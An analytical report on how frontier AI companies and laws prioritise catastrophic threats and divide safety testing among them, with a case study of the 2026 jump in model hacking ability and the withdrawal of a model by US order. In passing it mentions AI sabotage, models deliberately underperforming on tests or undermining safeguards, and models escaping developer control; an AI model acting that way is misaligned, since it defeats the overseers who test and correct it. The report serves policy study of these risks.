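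As of mid-November 2026, the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy was 3.4. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February with the rewrite of the policy, has a section for each of the four corresponding categories. The section on sabotage by AI systems is about 45 pages long, while the two on weapons total 24.

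The February report also explains how Anthropic chose its threats, which the earlier frameworks mostly did not. The company looks for threats that are both highly damaging and likely, that AI would clearly contribute to, and that are plausible in light of history. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Biological terrorism has been rare and has killed few people, so it qualifies only under that exception, and the tests had failed to establish whether AI changes the pattern. Still, Anthropic rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty and the other three risks as "very low" or "very low but not negligible", so by its own estimates it was not neglecting a larger danger among the four.

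The company says that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that some of the methods may carry over to other threats. It studies hacking, political bias and harm to children outside the policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still thought it "odd, even now" to leave hacking out of the main threat models. He understood the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought that in practice the company had to deal with it.

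The definitions have also changed. In February, the category of new weapons required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a lower threshold has covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it now applies only to models that can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz worries that this ignores other ways a model might help.

### The same list, different consequences

Anthropic's four thresholds differ a good deal in what the company commits to do when a model reaches them. For known chemical and biological weapons, it commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. For new weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. For misaligned AI systems, it promises to report on their abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to be able to argue that its systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage, but gives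 no guarantee.

For automated research, the plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks on model behavior, and outside review of the reports. These commitments are substantial, but they are mostly research and observation, and none would by itself slow automated research down. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

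This threshold has also been hard to define. It requires AI to make two years' progress at its former rate in one year, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (nine times nine). Anthropic has rewritten the definition twice since February. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same.

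METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

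On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner points out that outsiders cannot judge the decision because much of the forecasting evidence is secret.

Claude Opus 4 was released in 2025 with new protections because it was uncertain whether the model had reached a biological threshold. By contrast, meeting the threshold for automated research led only to plans, continued assessment and a promise of further reports. This is partly because the dangers differ. A classifier can block a stranger's question about a virus, but the people who automate AI research are the company's own staff, doing their jobs.

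### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other leading developers have not simply reproduced Anthropic's list.

| Threat | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | No |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
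| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Under study | Yes, with research | No |
| Manipulation | No | Handled elsewhere | Yes | No |

OpenAI made its largest change in April 2025, when the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the main list to three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The company moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research list, together with several aspects of loss of control, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological threats ten months later. It may have followed OpenAI's example, or both companies may have concluded independently that a chatbot adds little to such a project because the builder still has to obtain material such as uranium.

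OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures may work, and a ban on campaign use affects more people than a threshold no model has reached. But none of them requires a specific safeguard before release when a model gets a certain test result.

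The new criteria help explain the decision. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. An epidemic easily meets the last condition, while mass persuasion tends to work slowly and is hard to measure. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but requiring measurability means a danger can lose its threshold because researchers have not yet found a good test for it.

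Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding "harmful manipulation" to its risk document. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company as defining this by a model's power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it, including some with human participants. So a leading developer thought it could set a threshold for manipulation, which weakens the argument that the subject is too vague for one.

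Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, appeared two months after Anthropic's rewrite. GovAI had feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind did not follow Anthropic on the choice of threats, at least, and kept CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025), an announcement the company later updated, describes an extra set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

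Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had the shortest list, with only two areas: hacking, and chemical and biological weapons. A company that wanted to cover as few dangers as possible in a framework its peers would still recognise as proper would probably have chosen those two.

Anthropic has even made imitating competitors a written rule. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it. The promise covers only "our prioritized risks", so it would apply to a better way of preventing biological misuse but not to an advance by Google DeepMind against manipulation. The rule therefore encourages companies to become more alike in how they handle the threats already on the list, but does not encourage them to add others.

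### How an outside assessment graded the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, published the most thorough comparison of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It graded twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. Cohere disagreed with the priority given to biology, but evidently this had not led it to write a fuller policy of another kind, although criteria designed for catastrophic risks were bound to fit its approach poorly.

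Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unidentified dangers. They tended to work from fixed categories, such as CBRN weapons and hacking, and had no process for finding missing ones. This is a more serious fault than any single omission, because a company can correct an omission only if someone has the job of looking for it.

The assessment also found precautions against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. No company scored 25 per cent or more for defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders cannot check whether a company holds biology and hacking to the same standard. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let them all relax their standards together.

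SaferAI graded companies' written commitments, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Publishing such grades is the kind of professional pressure DiMaggio and Powell described, and the assessment encourages companies to adopt one another's leading practices. If they adopted the leading practices for finding unknown risks, becoming more alike might this time lengthen their list of threats.

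### From voluntary policies to law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the legal measure that most clearly prioritised biology. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold applied to specialised design tools, not chatbots, so it addressed only one of the two worries that Sandbrink had distinguished that year. The order's definition of a dangerous model also covered hacking and the evasion of human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the European Union nor California has since adopted a lower computing threshold for biology.

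European officials drew up a list that treats the threats more equally. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice released in July 2025, though Meta refused to sign it. Signatories must put four specified risks through the same stages of analysis: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks.

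The Code seems to have changed what companies write. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code appeared, though the timing is only suggestive. The evidence is better for OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations, covers the same four risks as the Code: hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is therefore back on OpenAI's official list of risks, in a document written for regulators. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework.

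In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect and keep those structures separate from their everyday work. A company's second framework could be an example, if the company uses the short list to make decisions and the longer one to satisfy officials. The second framework could also lead to real tests that the company would not otherwise have run, and it is impossible to tell from the texts alone which has happened.

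California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SaferAI notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

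Because of the last condition, the law covers hacking more narrowly than weapons. If a model helps a criminal expert with a nerve agent, the definition covers it when the likely toll is high enough. If the same model helps the same expert attack a power grid, the definition appears not to apply, because a person is directing the attack. The law does not cover election manipulation unless it involves deaths or damage on that scale through one of the listed routes.

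New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was similar in structure to California's law but set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. It covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

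Company policies and laws usually cover hacking and loss of control, but often with weaker triggers than for biological weapons. The gap is smallest for hacking at companies that give it a formal threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that a coming model had reached the highest level for hacking in its framework. For loss of control, the policies and laws more often call for monitoring, research and reports.

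Manipulation is closer to real neglect, since only Google DeepMind, of the four companies, has a threshold for it in its main framework. Concentration of power gets the least coverage. The four companies' frameworks leave it out, apart from Anthropic's brief mention of the global balance of power, and it is not among the Code's four specified risks or the catastrophes in California's law.

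## How testing effort is divided, and whether other threats lose by it

Company policies and laws set firmer triggers for action on biological weapons than on most other threats. This harms testing for the other threats only if that testing would otherwise have had more staff, money, time before a release or other scarce resources.

### A test for crowding out

A testing team might have ten person-months to spend, with six going to biology and four to all other threats. If two years later it has twenty person-months and spends fourteen on biology, biology's share has risen from 60 to 70 per cent, but the time spent on other threats has also risen, from four person-months to six.

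Whether biology crowded out the other threats depends on what would have happened without the focus on pathogens. Perhaps a donor who cares only about pandemics paid for eight of the ten new units. Without that donor, the team would have grown to twelve units and the other threats would still have had six, so they have lost nothing. Or perhaps the company had planned to double the team anyway and would have divided the twenty units equally. The other threats would then have had ten units, so they have lost four because of the focus, although they have more than before. Or alarm about pathogens may have been the only reason the company enlarged the team. Without it, the other threats would have stayed at four units, so they have gained two.

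The amount crowded out is the effort the other threats would otherwise have received minus the effort they did receive. In these three histories it is zero, four and minus two. An outsider who sees the team's figures for both years cannot tell which history produced them. Counting tests can show whether biology dominates and whether testing of another threat has fallen in absolute terms, but not how much effort the other threats would otherwise have received.

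### Specialists, access and deadlines

Some of the resources used in a biological test could not be used to test for other threats. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get information about new threats from a version without safeguards. Turner quotes them as saying that the model "shows weakness" at this kind of open-ended thinking. Few people have the knowledge to run such a test, but those who do could hardly have tested the model's hacking ability instead. OpenAI's own staff are more flexible, because an engineer who can prepare the secure environment the experts needed can probably do the same for tests of other threats.

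Outside testers also need access to a model before its public release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, before OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Biology and cybersecurity testers need not compete for this kind of access, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. It is harder to add people to act on the results. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. If the engineers who made that change were also working on problems found by other testers, some of those problems may have had to wait.

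Work on biology can also help with other threats. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for both biology and hacking. Organisations that do biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore protects against hacking in the same way as biological misuse, with blocks for the public and exemptions for vetted specialists. The order of events suggests that Anthropic reused what it learned from biology, though it might have arrived at the same design for hacking anyway.

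This kind of spillover has limits, since safeguards built for biology are most likely to help against the threats that most resemble it. A classifier screens user requests, so it works nearly as well for hacking as for biology. It is less useful against a model that misbehaves unprompted, and harmful persuasion would be hard for it to distinguish from ordinary advertising.

### What public benchmarks measure

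Pathogens look neglected in one large count of test questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks by the four risks specified in the European Code of Practice. They reviewed five leading developers' documentation and chose five benchmarks the developers used, plus a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. They left out coding and mathematics tests, which they thought had little direct bearing on safety.

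The Code lists abilities a model might have, such as hacking, and tendencies it might show, such as making things up. Prandi and colleagues had a language model label each question with the abilities and tendencies it tested. They chose the model whose labels agreed best with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. They then decided which abilities and tendencies could contribute to each of the four risks, since the Code does not specify this.

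| Risk | Questions counted towards it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Hacking | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 |

The last column counts only the questions that directly test manipulation, CBRN abilities, hacking or a model's autonomy. The figure for manipulation is much lower there, because nearly 94 per cent of the questions counted towards that risk test for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) or discriminatory bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from a general-knowledge exam, where any wrong answer can count as a hallucination. A wrong answer to a history question is little evidence of whether a model could persuade someone not to vote.

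The other totals are also inflated. The same 1,353 questions about lawlessness count towards both CBRN weapons and hacking. Of the 844 questions assigned to loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values. Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question in the collection tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research.

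So we cannot conclude from the 88.2 per cent that the industry has manipulation under control, or from the 1.7 per cent that it ignores biological weapons. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence that European rules require, and their figures support this. They go too far when they suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities, because developers also run specialised tests that the six benchmarks do not include. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, among the benchmarks in use, but left them out of the collection.

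Public benchmarks and company tests differ so much for good reasons. Developers use public benchmarks largely to show customers how capable a model is, so most of the questions cover general knowledge and reasoning. Publishing detailed questions on making a pathogen would help attackers, and any published questions may end up in a later model's training data. The most relevant biological tests are therefore often private. One private virology test that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 has 350 questions, about twenty times the number of questions directly about CBRN abilities in the six public benchmarks combined.

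### Counting tests in system cards

Company tests are a better guide to how developers divide their effort on catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the tests that nine companies reported for their leading models, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and graded the companies with help from seven outside experts. Readers can use the lists to compare the system cards of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though all three companies have since released newer models.

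In the count below, each test that the Institute names or describes counts once, however many questions it contains, and general testing by outside evaluators counts once per threat. Staff surveys, monitoring, overall judgements, bug bounties and checks on the quality of other tests are excluded.

| Threat | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and other CBRN weapons | 5 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
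| Scheming and misalignment | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Hacking | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Weapons, nearly all of them biological, have the most tests of any threat, but only 19 of the 63 (30 per cent). They have the most at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. Misalignment and automated research, which both relate to loss of control, have 27 tests combined. Manipulation has the fewest, and the Institute found none in OpenAI's card, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion outside its main framework.

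The result depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's six tests for automated research are mostly single tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code. Counting them as one suite would lower the total for that threat to seven and raise the share for weapons to 33 per cent. The lists are also the Institute's summaries, and its entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro draws on an earlier report about Gemini 3 Pro. No reasonable change to the rule would give weapons a majority, but several could change the order of the threats below them.

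Other companies are less balanced. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 reported tests in five areas of biology and chemistry, two tests of hacking and none of automated research. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only hacking and weapons, but its 2026 report on a model called Muse Spark has about 21 pages on loss of control, 19 on weapons and 16 on hacking. The Future of Life Institute found no details of risk tests for any of these threats, including pathogens, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or the Chinese developer Z.ai. A focus on pathogens therefore cannot explain why other threats got no visible attention at those four companies.

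Comparing two dates comes closer to testing for crowding out. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had itemised tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the same counting rule, weapons tests rose from 16 in that set to 19 in the later one, hacking tests rose from 11 to 12, and automated research tests fell from 13 to 12. Weapons widened their lead over hacking, as biology did in the example of the team, but the number of hacking tests did not fall.

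The fall in automated research is too small to mean much, and the number of tests can be a misleading measure of effort. To decide whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied on how fast its models' abilities were improving overall and on the judgement of the official responsible for its safety policy, rather than on its research tasks. The official drew on day-to-day use of the model, conversations with employees and observation of their research. Forming that judgement may have taken more senior staff time than a benchmark would, but it adds nothing to the number of tests.

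Newer documents suggest that misalignment now takes up the most space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning from page 20 to page 70, before the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report is more than 65 pages long, compared with about 45 pages on sabotage by AI in the February edition. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's November system card, has 19 headings on alignment and one on biological threats, although the headings partly reflect what Mowshowitz found new.

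Pages are a poor measure of effort too. The exercise that Mowshowitz discusses under the biology heading involved two scenarios, with 16 people in each and a limit of 16 hours per person. If everyone used the full time, they spent 512 hours, not counting the grading of their reports. An automated test of a model's honesty could fill as many pages without taking up any volunteer's time. Companies would also have reason to do much of the alignment work even if they weren't concerned about catastrophe, because customers don't want a model that lies about whether it finished a task.

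Old biological tests may also persist after they have lost much of their purpose. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High, the lower of its two danger levels, for both biology and hacking. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has sections for both High and Critical tests in biology, but only a Critical section for hacking. Repeating an old benchmark takes little work and allows comparison with earlier models, so this need not have taken much effort away from other threats. It would matter more if OpenAI also repeated long trials with human volunteers to test for a level it had already assumed as a precaution.

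Cybersecurity tests, like biological ones, are replaced when models outgrow them. By the time of Opus 4.7, models had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's hacking puzzles, and the company was looking for new measures. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for its 5.1 models on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym, none of which appears in the Institute's list for Opus 4.7. Growth in the set of biological tests therefore doesn't in itself show that biology gets special treatment.

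### Chemical weapons and the "lone wolf virus terrorist"

The strongest case that the focus on pathogens takes testing effort away from other threats involves other weapons in the same category. The first warnings about AI and weapons were about nerve agents, yet Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had neglected chemical weapons.

In late 2025 the Institute found that Anthropic had run no internal or outside evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and xAI's tests of Grok 4 gave priority to biology, although xAI included some chemistry questions. Google DeepMind was the exception, with tests covering chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. By the time of Opus 4.7, Anthropic had added two chemistry experts to the nine biologists who tested the model. None of the 19 weapons tests counted above is about chemical weapons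 alone.

Two later documents also suggest that a shared chemical and biological heading can hide a gap in chemical testing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic rated that model for new chemical and biological weapons. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for that threshold, from May 2026, is a task in designing RNA sequences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical" risks, and all eight appear from their titles to be biological. Some lean towards biology is to be expected for a life sciences model, but OpenAI also assessed the model's skill in medicinal chemistry as a benefit.

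In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February essay in *Time*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that this narrowness is dangerous. They welcome companies' attention to pandemics but think the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They say it neglects states and organised groups, as well as explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. The technical steps differ for each type of weapon, so a test about viruses cannot replace one about nerve gas.

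Their point about technical steps is convincing. A model could be excellent at diagnosing why cells in a dish died but know little about handling a corrosive chemical, or the reverse. Some general skills carry over, such as planning a long project, but a virology benchmark mostly does not measure those.

The charge about lone attackers is weaker. One of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds covers well-resourced teams seeking new weapons, and an earlier version of its policy covered help to state programmes. Google DeepMind writes its questions for attackers with different levels of resources. A fairer criticism is that companies consider organised groups but have little idea what those groups can already do, and Hersman and Nelson make a version of this argument too. Because companies lack classified intelligence about these groups, and governments don't have the companies' knowledge of their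 models and suspicious users, the essay proposes partnerships in which security-cleared staff from both sides work together.

Hersman and Nelson also argue that neglecting smaller weapons makes a pandemic more likely. Someone who asks a chatbot about explosives today may be practising for a biological attack, so a system that monitors only for the worst case would miss the early signs. Aum Shinrikyo offers some support for this, since it worked on both chemical and biological weapons. But one sect is weak evidence for a general pattern, and most people who ask about explosives presumably have no interest in biological weapons.

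A company with money for one more test has to choose which threat to test for. Suppose the first test for any weapon has an even chance of catching a dangerous ability, and each later test has an even chance of catching one that the earlier tests missed. A sixth biological test then adds a 1-in-64 chance of catching the ability, while a first chemical test adds a 1-in-2 chance, which is 32 times as much.

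The choice of test also depends on how many people each threat could kill, and an epidemic could kill far more. If an epidemic would kill a million people and a chemical attack a thousand, the chemical test would save more lives on average only if AI-assisted chemical attacks were more than about 31 times as likely as AI-assisted epidemics. They might well be, since Aum Shinrikyo succeeded only with its chemical weapons. These numbers are only illustrative, because real tests overlap and differ in cost, but someone could rank pathogens first and still think the next test should be chemical.

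Chemical testing at Anthropic has grown in absolute terms despite the focus on biology. The company ran no chemical tests for Sonnet 4.5, but two of the eleven experts for Opus 4.7 were chemists. Anthropic could have added chemists sooner at little cost, because it already had a threshold that named chemical weapons, a version of the model without safeguards and a procedure for expert testing. The delay therefore looks more like a matter of attention than of money. Anthropic may have felt that it had dealt with weapons once it had tested for viruses, or it may have deliberately decided that chemical attacks are too small to count as catastrophes. The published tests do not show which explanation is right.

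### What companies do not publish

Developers mostly do not disclose how they divide safety budgets and staff among threats. The number of tests is a weak substitute because a benchmark run in an afternoon counts as much as a trial that lasts months. System cards also include only the tests that a company chooses to report. Some work on chemical and nuclear weapons may be secret for good reasons, in which case the cards make those threats look more neglected than they are.

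Outside the companies, governments, charities and specialist firms also pay for tests. As with the donor in the example, this work may not reduce testing for other threats. But a free biological test could also lead a company to spend its engineers' time fixing biological problems instead of looking for other kinds.

Developers could publish a yearly table of staff time and spending on each threat, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, without telling an attacker how to make a weapon. Outsiders could then check whether work on hacking, manipulation or chemical weapons lost staff in the years when work on biology gained them. A transfer of people from one threat to another would be much better evidence of crowding out than any count of tests.

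## What happened when AI hacking ability jumped in 2026

No developer has published such figures, but events in 2026 provided rougher evidence. The hacking ability of the best AI models rose sharply that spring, after companies and governments had given pathogens special attention for three years. If that focus had led them to neglect hacking, they would probably have had few tests for it and no plans for acting on the results, and they would have responded slowly. These events are weaker evidence about other threats, because hacking already had more tests and firmer thresholds than manipulation or chemical weapons.

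### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff began widely using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. They had first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems. In later testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote code to exploit them, often without human help.

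The company announced on 7 April that it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

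Some sceptics suspected that the claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability were marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills. For exploiting a flaw that someone has already found, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

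The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, but Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

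The jump was surprising mainly because it came seven months early. On the earlier trend, models would have reached the same level by about November 2026, so a company that expected to need a hacking threshold would have needed one that year even without the jump.

### The order to withdraw Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department issued an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, which it did that night.

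According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check its side.

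The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* attributes the change to a joint security review by the company and the department. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A few weeks of alarm about hacking had led to a stronger federal intervention than three years of warnings about pathogens. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order against Anthropic as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

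### What was ready beforehand

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI hacking ability since 2023 and kept building harder tests as models improved (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built tougher simulations, and by December two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, had solved the hardest one in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Testers replaced tests that had become too easy, much as they had in biology, but a success in hacking meant more because the model had carried out the attack on a realistic network.

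Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also warned, in an assessment of the years to 2027, that the most significant development would probably be AI help with finding and exploiting flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump two months before Glasswing.

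Planned responses were less consistent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had formal thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic, whose model made the jump, did not. It had removed hacking from its main safety policy in February, the month its staff started using Mythos Preview. Its assessment of the model under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic still withheld the model because of its hacking ability, which was the company's most restrictive decision about a model to that point. A footnote to the system card says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

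Anthropic's handling of biology a year earlier makes a useful comparison.

| | Biology, May 2025 | Hacking, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Inconclusive | Nearly all saturated |
| Written threshold | Yes | No |
| Grounds for acting | Could not rule out danger | Thousands of serious flaws found |
| Safeguards for public use | Ready at release | Still in development |
| First step | Release with protections | No general release |

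Anthropic announced Glasswing six weeks after Mythos Preview was first widely used inside the company. In biology, 20 months had passed between the company's first written policy and the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, although for most of that time no model seemed close to dangerous. Anthropic responded quickly to hacking once the evidence arrived, but its safeguards weren't finished. As a result, the public waited another nine weeks for a model of this class, and Anthropic planned to test its new protections on a less capable model first.

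If anything, the work on pathogens shortened that wait. According to the system card, the company monitors Mythos Preview with classifiers similar to its earlier ones, which it first used against biological weapons. The Mythos Preview classifiers sort requests into three groups: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but great potential for harm, such as developing an exploit; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws.

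It is less clear whether the focus on pathogens explains why Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. The company had argued for concentrating on a few risks, and two of its four thresholds were for biology, so a longer policy might have included hacking. But Anthropic reserved the policy for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it may have left hacking out for that reason alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered both threats, so a focus on biology does not force a company to drop hacking.

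A written threshold would not necessarily have led to more caution. OpenAI had one, treated GPT-5.5 as having reached it, and still put the model on general sale with safeguards. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, though the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. The main advantage of a threshold would have been to require Anthropic to act, whereas defenders got their head start because the company chose to give it to them.

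The government's lack of preparation is clearer. Officials had no established procedure for judging whether Fable's safeguards were good enough, although the company says it had worked with them for weeks to test the safeguards. They had no such procedure for biology either, so too much attention to pathogens is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

### The autumn attacks

For months after Glasswing, the feared wave of attacks did not appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months and said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous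 month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

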